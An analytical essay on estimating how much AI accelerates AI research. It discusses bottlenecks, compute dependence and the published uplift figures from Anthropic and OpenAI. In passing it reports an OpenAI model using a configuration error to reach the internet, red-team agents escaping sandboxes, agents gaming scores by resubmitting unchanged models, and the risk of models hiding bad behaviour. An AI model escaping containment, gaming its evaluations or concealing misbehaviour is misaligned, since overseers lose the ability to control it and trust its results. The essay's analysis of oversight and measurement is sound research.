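In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It also stopped all use of those models with tools, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal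 inference of our frontier models" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

A model that can't use tools can't edit files, launch experiments or read their logs. For those 11 days, OpenAI's best models could do very little of the work that had made them useful to its researchers, although their weights hadn't changed.

How much a lab loses from such a pause depends on what its staff can still use. In the base case, M would fall from 1.6 to 1 if the pause took away all the lab's AI, but only to 1.5 if staff could go back to the previous model, which adds 2 units of labour instead of 3. Over 90 days that included an 11-day pause, M would average 1.53 if staff had no AI during the pause and 1.59 if they had the previous model. OpenAI's pause applied to its most capable models, so the second figure is probably closer. But the pause also stopped training runs and evaluations, many of which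 are themselves experiments, so research would have slowed even if no researcher had ever used AI.

During part of the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI then fixed those flaws. This work took a lot of AI labour and was well worth doing, but it isn't software progress as defined for M.

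The new rules stayed in place after the pause ended. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted training only after it had barred internet access. A model under such a rule may need people to fetch what it would otherwise look up or download.

Milder restrictions lower M slightly but continuously. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra runs with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it watches. For a lab in the toy model that uses 5% of its research compute on AI, taking the monitoring compute out of that 5% would cut AI labour from 3 units to 2.5 and M from 1.54 to 1.49. False alarms would lower M further, and OpenAI's estimate doesn't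 include them.

### Amdahl's law

Bottlenecks like review are examples of Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI makes a share p of some work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − p). Lab A gives the model 80% of its coding, which is 40% of all its researchers' work, so its labour multiplier can't exceed 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. In the toy model, experiments take as long as people's work, so the model speeds up only 20% of the whole research process, and M can't exceed 1.25. Lab A's M is already 1.22, and coding now takes only 14 of its researchers' 64 hours, so speeding up coding further would barely help.

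Kokotajlo and Lifland again reply that a lab can get past such a limit by choosing better experiments. Suppose Lab A's model also chose experiments so well that the lab learned twice as much from each hour of chip time. In the toy model, E would rise to 2, and M would rise to 1.75, well above its supposed limit of 1.25.

This reply matters a great deal because Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves say that without better choices of experiment, progress would run into sharply diminishing returns from limited hardware and waiting times. Their larger multipliers assume that AI can become at least 1,000 times better than the best humans through its choice of experiments alone. They assume this because they see no sharp drop in returns at the top of the human range and know of no reason to think that humans are close to the limit. Those are reasons to expect some improvement over the best humans, but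 they don't come close to establishing a factor of 1,000, since nobody has observed a researcher even ten times better than today's best.

For the reply to apply to a lab today, the lab's AI must first choose better than its researchers would. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model from November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

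However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. By those figures, a model that made every decision would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak. A lab would gain more by asking the model for a second opinion and letting the researcher decide, provided the researcher can tell when the model is right.

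The lab also has to act on the better choices. Anthropic says its staff, working with very capable models, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. If a few senior people still decide which ideas get compute, and have no more time than before, good suggestions will wait in the same queue as bad ones.

So Amdahl's law is a good guide for a lab that uses AI to do its existing tasks faster, with the same people choosing the experiments and approving the results. That describes Lab A and, it seems, most of what the developer studies measured. The law is a much weaker guide for a lab that lets AI decide which experiments to run and has good evidence that it decides well. Such a lab is still limited by having to run the experiments, but that limit no longer follows from how its researchers used to spend their time.

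## Which research the model is used for

A lab can use the same model to develop a theory of why training works, run ordinary experiments or prepare a large training run. M differs among these uses because they need different amounts of compute and because some produce results that are easier to check. Current models do much better where checking is easy.

### How much the work depends on compute

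The toy model's base case has a labour weight of 0.5, which can represent ordinary experiments. Suppose the weight is 0.9 for theory and 0.2 for large training runs. If AI raises labour from 1 to 4 while experiment compute stays at 1, M for theory is 1 / (0.9/4 + 0.1/1) = 3.08.

| Kind of research | Labour weight | M | Ceiling on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.9 | 3.08 | 10 |
| Ordinary experiments | 0.5 | 1.60 | 2 |
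| Large training runs | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

A different elasticity of substitution would change these numbers but not their order. With an elasticity of 1, they would be 3.48, 2 and 1.32.

The weights are illustrative, but one answer to Kokotajlo and Lifland's Slack poll suggests what real ones might be. An AI safety researcher thought that losing 90% of their compute would halve the speed of empirical work but not slow theoretical work at all. In the toy model, that halving implies a labour weight of about 0.89, so the 0.9 in the table fits this person's empirical work better than their theoretical work. A frontier lab's weights are probably lower. But a weight of 0.5 implies that the same cut would reduce research to 18% of its normal speed, well below the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for frontier researchers. The base case may therefore overstate how much ordinary research depends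 on compute.

A lab that moved staff to research with a high labour weight would raise its M, but whether the lab benefits depends on how useful the extra research is.

### How easily the results can be checked

If a task comes with a quick and reliable score, an AI can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best one, even if its judgement is poor. Without such a score, it has to decide whether an idea failed because the idea was bad or because the test was. In the toy model, having a score or not affects how much useful labour the AI adds.

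Anthropic gives each new model a task with a clear score. The model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The 52x compares the finished code with the starting code, not how fast Claude works. It also depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and a frontier lab's engineers have already spent years tuning their code. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that is 50% efficient, which nobody can make more than twice as fast. In the toy model, a lab that got twice as much out of its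 experiment compute but no other help from AI would have an M of 1.33.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on a broader task that still had a score. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

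The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method closed. It combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved on all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that taking the best of so many noisy scores overstates the agents'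 performance.

The agents also needed good tests. When they had only one benchmark to optimise, their gains didn't carry over to other benchmarks. In 39 of the 1,601 attempts they cheated, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Opus 4.8, research questions with no score to optimise. They took the questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

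The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and debugging machines that kept crashing, but they showed poor judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, some of them made up or chosen by hand, and dropped the ideas when those tests failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human experts later complained about, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

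Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Still, the flaws they describe don't sound like matters of taste.

| | Model | Task | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Speed up code that trains a small model | Speed relative to the starting code | About 52x |
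| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Train away ten known failures | Benchmarks, including one the agents never saw | Improvement on all ten |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Answer two open research questions | Grades from the original authors, out of 6 | 2 and 1 |

These results have no common scale, since faster code can't be converted into a referee's grade, and none of the figures is an M. But the second and third rows use the same model, so a difference in weights can't explain why one set of agents did so well and the other so badly. The most obvious explanation is the lack of a score, though the budgets, software and subjects also differed.

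AI may still be useful for research on open questions despite its failures with them, for example by doing the engineering. If engineering used to take half of the researchers' time and the agents now did all of it instantly, the labour multiplier would be 2 and M would be 1.33 in the base case.

Suppose, more generally, that AI raises research labour fourfold where results are easy to check, but only by half where they are hard to check:

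| Kind of research | M, easy to check | M, hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3.08 | 1.43 |
| Ordinary experiments | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Large training runs | 1.18 | 1.07 |

Theory that a computer can verify, such as a formal proof, belongs in the left column, but a theory of why neural networks learn what they do belongs in the right column, where theory mostly loses the advantage of needing little compute.

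### Adding up different kinds of research

A lab that does several kinds of research needs a rule for combining their multipliers into one M. For example, a lab without AI might spend half of each year on theory, where the multiplier is 3.08, and half on large training runs, where it is 1.18.

If the progress from theory and the progress from training work add together, M is the average of the two multipliers, 2.13. If the lab has to finish both before either is useful, M is 1.70. AI cuts the six months of theory to about two and the six months of training work to about five, so a year's work takes just over seven months.

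The rule also affects what the lab should do next. If progress in theory and progress in training add together, the lab can raise M towards 3.08 by moving everyone to theory, as long as the additional theory is worth as much as the first half. If overall progress needs both, extra theory is worthless until the training work catches up.

The gains from many training improvements add up on a logarithmic scale. If better data halves the compute a lab needs and a better training algorithm halves it again, the lab needs a quarter of the original compute.

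An essay called *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses at how this has worked in practice. It compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, with nanochat, a recent open model that performs about as well and cost 600 times less to train. The essay attributes 6x of this to cheaper hardware, 5x to better learning algorithms, 2.5x to optimising the code for particular chips and setups, and 8x to better data. (The author claims no expertise and offers the breakdown only as a plausible one.)

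The software improvements multiply to 100x. On a logarithmic scale, learning algorithms contribute 35% of the gain, optimisation 20% and data 45%. If the same shares applied to a lab today, an AI that doubled the pace of optimisation work alone would give an M of 1.20, while one that doubled the pace of data work alone would give 1.45.

Even improvements to the same training run can overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several well-known improvements to language models one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the combined gain was only 7.9x. Adding up AI's contributions from separate teams can exaggerate a lab's progress in the same way.

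### When AI improves only one of two algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where the gains from AI fade even though the AI keeps working just as well. Suppose training needs two processes, and the lab can't skip either. Their compute costs add, so overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process like this:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process starts with half the total cost, and that people working without AI would halve the cost of both every year. AI makes research on process 2 go four times as fast, so that its cost falls 16-fold a year, but doesn't help with process 1. M is then the average of 1 and 4, weighted by each process's share of the remaining cost:

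| Time since AI began helping | Process 1's share of cost | M |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2.50 |
| 6 months | 74% | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 89% | 1.33 |
| 2 years | 98% | 1.05 |

After two years, the AI is still speeding up research on process 2 fourfold, but process 2 now takes so few resources that improving it further hardly matters. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst of progress a "growth spurt". Someone who measured M at the start and assumed it would last would badly overestimate the lab's progress.

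A lab would move people from process 2 to process 1. If half the staff had worked on each, and doubling the staff on process 1 doubled its pace, M would settle near 2 instead of 1. But doubling the staff usually doesn't double the pace, and some specialists wouldn't be much use on process 1.

Work on a process can also stop yielding gains because little is left to improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* estimates that optimising a hasty first version of some training code might make it 20 times as efficient, but that code people have already worked on for months would gain more like 3x. New chips keep creating optimisation work, but much of it only restores the efficiency the lab had before the upgrade.

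Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results take few resources to check, such as making models less expensive to run, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to check. This suggests that today's multipliers may partly reflect a temporary speedup. They want labs to record which kinds of algorithm AI is improving most, because a single value of M doesn't show whether a gain is temporary or lasting.

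### Gains that grow with scale

The 7.9x that Gundlach and colleagues measured applies only to very small models. It is the gap in compute between a modern Transformer and an LSTM, the kind of network researchers commonly used for language before 2017. To reach a better level of performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. Extending the trend to the amounts of compute labs used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77x. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for real systems are extrapolations.

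If the value of an algorithm grows with scale, measured progress can continue after research has stopped. The *nature of LLM algorithmic progress* essay describes a hypothetical field that switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger Transformers until 2025. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale. The usual measurement would then show another tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about 39% a year, although nobody had improved any algorithm after 2018.

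Measured progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. This field makes steady progress for seven years when compared with the LSTM, but none when compared with the 2018 Transformer.

The definition of M holds training compute almost fixed, which should exclude gains that come from scale alone. But anyone who estimates M from real training records has to remove those gains. Suppose a lab's software appears to improve 3-fold a year without AI, and a factor of 1.39 comes from scale. If AI doubles the pace of discoveries, the measured rate rises only 1.7-fold, because the part due to scale stays the same.

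Comparing progress at different scales can cause a larger error. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Someone who used the first figure as the no-AI baseline and the second as a lab's current pace would get an M of 2.26, even if the lab used no AI.

Gundlach and colleagues' results are also relevant to how much open-ended research matters. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer appear years apart, and that most progress in between comes from incremental work of the kind Claude already does well. If so, a model that fails at open questions could still give a lab a high M. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

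Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the Transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected how labs divide compute between larger models and more data. Big ideas therefore seem more important than Anthropic's argument suggests, although the reconstruction covers only pretraining and much of the gain appeared only as labs scaled up.

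The Chinchilla rule, however, didn't need a very imaginative AI. According to the *nature of LLM algorithmic progress* essay, finding the mistake took an expensive series of very large training runs. A lab could easily check the answer, but only after paying for the runs. This case belongs in the bottom left of the earlier table, where four times the labour gives an M of only 1.18.

### Capabilities and safety

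Kokotajlo and Lifland recognise that AI may lead labs to pursue different research agendas, but they tell readers to reduce such differences "to a single dimension for simplicity". A forecast with one number per milestone needs a simplification like this, but the number can't show which research has sped up.

The multiplier, M, also can't show which abilities have improved. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at tuning training code without improving as quickly at work for which labs lack good data. A lab could then have a high M by one measure of capability while its customers notice little change.

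M's largest omission is safety research. M covers only software progress, so most safety work doesn't count towards it. If every AI company used Chen and colleagues' agents to fix all ten failures, M would stay the same.

Uneven speedups across research areas matter because they can change the order of discoveries. Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away without AI and the safeguards for it are two years away. If AI speeds up capabilities research by 3x and safety research by only 1.2x, the capability arrives after 12 months and the safeguards after 20. The safeguards then arrive eight months after the capability instead of a year before it.

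In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure, and they want companies to track the two separately. For example, a model that learns to hide its bad behaviour can look safer without being safer. Despite their own good results, Chen and colleagues also worry that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case a lab couldn't test hundreds of fixes at 30 minutes each.

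*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the more serious risk that AI systems will produce safety research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The lab would then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. If a multiplier for safety research counted such results as progress, it would be too high.

Safety research has one advantage in that much of it needs little compute. In the toy model, theory that is hard to check has a multiplier (M) of 1.43, higher than the 1.18 for large training runs that are easy to check. So safety research won't necessarily fall behind.

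Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little work, but the audit covered only the failures that the agent was trying to fix. Agents have no score to improve on failures that nobody has yet thought to test for.

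## What published claims state and what they leave out

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several forecasters published figures for how much AI speeds up AI research or how much of that research it does. None of these figures comes with all the conditions that determine M. Most describe one company in one month, so they reflect the number of copies, the experiment compute and the research agenda that company had at the time. Anyone applying a figure to another lab, or to the same lab a year later, needs to know what those were.

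### Anthropic's survey

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company started using internally in February 2026 and described publicly in April. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean (an average that gives less weight to very high answers) was about 4x.

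Anthropic did not present the uplift it observed as a progress multiplier, because testing promising ideas at scale also takes compute. It put the effect on overall progress below 2x, based on its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. It thought reaching 2x would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it had observed.

The card states the baseline clearly but omits the survey question, the number of respondents and the elasticity Anthropic used. It also gives no figures for copies or experiment compute.

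What Anthropic published is consistent with quite different values of "below 2x", such as 1.28x and 1.57x. Suppose software accounts for two thirds of overall progress, the share Redwood Research prefers. Doubling overall progress then requires an M of 2.5. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, 40 times the labour gives that M if the exponent on labour is about 0.25, and four times the labour gives an M of 1.41 and an overall speed-up of 1.28x. With the toy model's elasticity of 0.5, and weights chosen so that 40 times the labour still gives an M of 2.5, four times the labour gives an M of 1.86 and an overall speed-up of 1.57x.

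In June, Anthropic described a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, which may be the same survey. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the claim plausible.

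The wording about projects matters a lot because the speedup depends on which work is counted. In the earlier example, the researcher with the dashboard was 2x as fast on her old job list and 5.6x as fast on her new one. The poll asked for something close to the first measure. If respondents followed the wording, they can't have reached 4x by counting work that nobody would have done by hand.

An earlier survey shows how much the choice of average matters. In November 2025, Anthropic published a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among Claude Opus 4.5's heaviest users, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk quoted in *wunan's shortform*. Wijk suspected that these self-reported figures were inflated. The difference between that 2x and the later 4x doesn't show that uplift doubled in four months, because the first survey covered power users and the second covered research staff more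 generally.

### Greenblatt's criticism

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the card's 4x doesn't correspond to any clear notion of uplift. Besides the three kinds of labour multiplier described earlier, respondents might have been thinking of the share of their work that AI does. Someone whose AI does 90% of their work might call that 10x, but having AI do that share is far less useful than working ten times as fast at everything.

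If AI were as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work at 4x speed, his median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder would drop from about four years to 1.3 years. He thinks the 4x figure is very unlikely, and his own guess was about 1.55x. He believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Greenblatt also disagrees with Anthropic about how uplift turns into progress. By his calculation, a true 4x would make overall progress about 1.75x as fast, which is already near the 2x at which Anthropic's safety policy applies. The estimates of how much labour it takes to double overall progress differ enormously:

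| Source of the estimate | Labour multiplier needed for 2x overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research, if the exponent on labour is 0.7 | 3.7x |
| Redwood Research, best guess of 0.55 | 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8x |
| Redwood Research, if the exponent is 0.3 | 21x |
| Anthropic | About 40x |

Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible". By his formula, doubling overall progress would take a labour multiplier of 21 at 0.3 and 3.7 at 0.7. If the exponent is 0.7, a real labour multiplier of 4 would make overall progress 2.1x as fast, and Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. The company's conclusion therefore depends on the exponent, which it hasn't published in the card. Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish its reasoning, even informally, or have third parties review it.

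He also offers a more charitable reading. If the survey mostly measured how impressed people were, Anthropic may only have meant that overall progress would double by the time such a survey returned 40x. That would be a claim about the survey's scale, not about how much labour a lab needs.

Anthropic's June description fills some of these gaps by giving the number of respondents and the comparison they made. Anthropic also shared a private document with METR for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The document included the questions from an internal survey on model use, details of follow-up with participants and some results from monitoring for acceleration. It predates Mythos Preview, so it doesn't explain the 4x. The disagreement over 5x and 40x is also about how research works, so better survey questions wouldn't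 resolve it.

### Crediting the AI or the researchers

Mythos Preview was a bigger improvement than Anthropic had expected from its earlier models. To measure this, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using many internal benchmarks, and compared how fast the score rose across recent models and across older ones. It rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast across the recent models, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods.

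This ratio differs from a progress multiplier because it compares a company with its own past, so more chips, more staff or one lucky discovery could each raise it.

Anthropic attributes the jump to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time hadn't helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

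The company also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. In each case, the contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. For some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Interviews like these are good evidence of who had an idea, but estimating M also requires knowing how much later the result would have arrived without AI. Suppose the researchers had the whole idea themselves, but AI wrote enough of the experiment code for them to get the result in six months instead of eight. M for that project would be 1.33, even though the advance was a human one. The interviewees may have allowed for this when they said they had no significant help, but Anthropic gives no estimate of the time saved.

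Anthropic adds that the jump happened before anyone could use Mythos Preview, so any help from AI must have come from weaker models. Greenblatt thinks this argument points the wrong way. If weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. (He considers this a fairly minor problem with the card.)

Anthropic also uses the slope to argue that AI can't be accelerating progress much if capabilities aren't improving faster than before. That follows only if progress without AI would have continued at its old pace. If it would have slowed by half as ideas got harder to find, Anthropic could reach an M of 2 with no change in the slope.

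Anthropic relied mainly on judgement. Its staff had used the model every day, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes these decisions, concluded that the model was nowhere near able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

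In July, Anthropic also found no dramatic acceleration attributable to AI in its assessment of Claude Opus 5. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That statement is closer to a claim about M than the 4x figure is, because it compares research as a whole with research without AI, but it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate.

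### Anthropic's automation index

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which places work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human in the loop, and "leads" is one level below the top. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at this level can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at the top level.

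In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They may be a sign of that, but Claude's share of the work can't show how much time anyone saved.

Two imaginary labs with Anthropic's figures illustrate the problem. At both, AI leads 26% of the work, collaborates on 64% and does less on the other 10%. In this example, the shares are weighted by how long people would need to do the work by hand. At the first lab, supervising AI takes half as long as doing the work by hand, and collaborating with it saves no time. At the second, supervising takes a tenth as long, and collaborating halves the time.

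| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI leads | 26% | 26% |
| Hours needed for what used to take 100 | 87 | 44.6 |
| Labour multiplier | 1.15 | 2.24 |
| M in the toy model, with E at 1 | 1.07 | 1.38 |

If Anthropic's shares instead describe the work it does today, including tasks that nobody would have done without AI, the true labour multiplier could be lower still.

The ratings have weaknesses. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that companies have no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from rating errors alone. It is good evidence that people at Anthropic now work differently.

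Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. If they ran around the clock, they would work the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour workdays each day.

### OpenAI's measures of research acceleration

OpenAI reports a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. At that ratio, Anthropic's 90,000 agent-workdays would need about 29,000 researchers, far more than the company has. Either Anthropic runs many more agents per person, or the two companies count agents differently.

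eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio also doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's agents would add 3.1 units of labour for each human unit, and M in the toy model would be 1.61. If it were worth a tenth as much, M would be 1.13. Someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

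OpenAI published these figures in September to show how far it had got towards automating research, and announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This describes only what the system can do, so a lab could have such an intern while running very few copies of it.

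OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but gave no multiplier, and it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its other measures. In August, one of those measures, the number of experiments per active experimenter, reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. More chips would let people run more experiments even without AI help, so the increase can't be attributed to agents. The average could also rise if people who used to run one or two experiments stopped running any, because it counts only active experimenters.

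OpenAI's figures give some idea of which research work the agents help with. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to do to communicating results. Output of all six kinds grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. Activity in the company's technical support channel also fell, apparently because researchers were asking agents for help instead.

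The date of a figure matters too. OpenAI's 3.1 figure dates from mid-August, just after the company restricted its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. In the week after the restrictions began on 7 August, the chips allocated to training work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A figure from July or October would reflect a different mix of models at the same company.

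### Four figures for uplift

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast starts from coding uplift, and Kokotajlo weighs several other figures in reaching his estimate of 2x:

| Figure | What it measures | Whose work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x to 1.2x | Time saved on coding tasks in METR's follow-up trial | Open-source developers |
| 1.7x | Research labour as a whole, in a private estimate by Greenblatt | Staff at AI companies |
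| 2x | Coding speed, in Kokotajlo's estimate | Engineers at the leading AI companies |
| 4x | Productivity, in Anthropic's survey | Anthropic's technical staff |

The 1.7x and 2x figures are more consistent than they seem. In April, Greenblatt thought that AI sped up research engineering by 1.75x and all research labour by 1.55x. If the relationship between the two stayed the same, a 1.7x speedup for all research labour would correspond to about 2x for engineering.

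METR's figures come from a trial with different people, many of whom withheld the tasks where AI would have helped most. The results are consistent with a 2x figure at AI companies but give it little support.

The 4x figure conflicts with the others, unless Anthropic's staff ignored the wording of the question. Kokotajlo treats it as evidence about coding, but Anthropic asked about productivity in general. If researchers used to spend 80% of their time on code and AI sped up nothing else, a 4x gain across all their work would require a 16x coding uplift. If the share was below 75%, no coding uplift would be enough. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder at around 20x. Taken literally, the survey would mean that by April Anthropic had either almost automated coding or also sped up much of its other research work. Both are hard to reconcile with the card's long description of the model's mistakes.

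The forecast depends heavily on which of these figures is used. In the project's simple model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a fixed interval, which Kokotajlo estimates at five months. At that rate, uplift takes 21 months to reach 20x from a starting value of 2x, 13 months from 4x, and 33 months from 1.2x.

The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The project argues that staff probably exaggerate, but that this wouldn't change the trend much unless the exaggeration had grown. That is reasonable if each survey asked similar people a similar question, because a change in either would look just like an improvement in AI.

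### The claims side by side

If a condition is missing from a published figure, the publisher may have left it out or the quantity may not depend on it. Coding uplift, for example, doesn't depend directly on experiment compute.

| Claim | Quantity | Baseline | Copies | Experiment compute | Integration | Research agenda | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: about 4x | Staff productivity | No AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Spring 2026 |
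| Anthropic: below 2x | Overall progress | No AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Spring 2026 |
| Redwood Research: 1.55x | Research labour | No AI, or only AI from 2020 | Not stated | Doesn't apply | Not stated | Not stated | April 2026 |
| AI Futures Project: 2x | Coding speed | No AI | Not stated | Doesn't apply | Not stated | Coding only | August 2026 |
| Anthropic's index: 26% | Share of R&D work that AI leads | None, as it is a share | About 30,000 agents at a time | Not stated | Share of work at each level | 6% of R&D compute goes to safety | August 2026 |
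| OpenAI: 3.1 | Agent-workdays per human workday | None, as it is a ratio | 3.1 per human workday | Growing, amount not stated | Success and intervention rates | Six kinds of work | Mid-August 2026 |

The two claims that describe copies, integration and research in most detail don't report a speed-up, and the claims that do report one leave out nearly everything about the lab. So nobody outside these companies can combine the rows into an estimate of M, although each company presumably has enough information to make its own.

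### What counts as crossing a threshold

AI companies also use multipliers in their safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. The policies have to define these multipliers more exactly than a survey result does, because the company is supposed to add the precautions when a model meets the definition.

Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D has two alternative conditions. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It meets the second if automating AI research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. Doubling staff or code per person doesn't meet the second condition, and Anthropic expects that either would have to grow far more than twofold to double the pace of progress.

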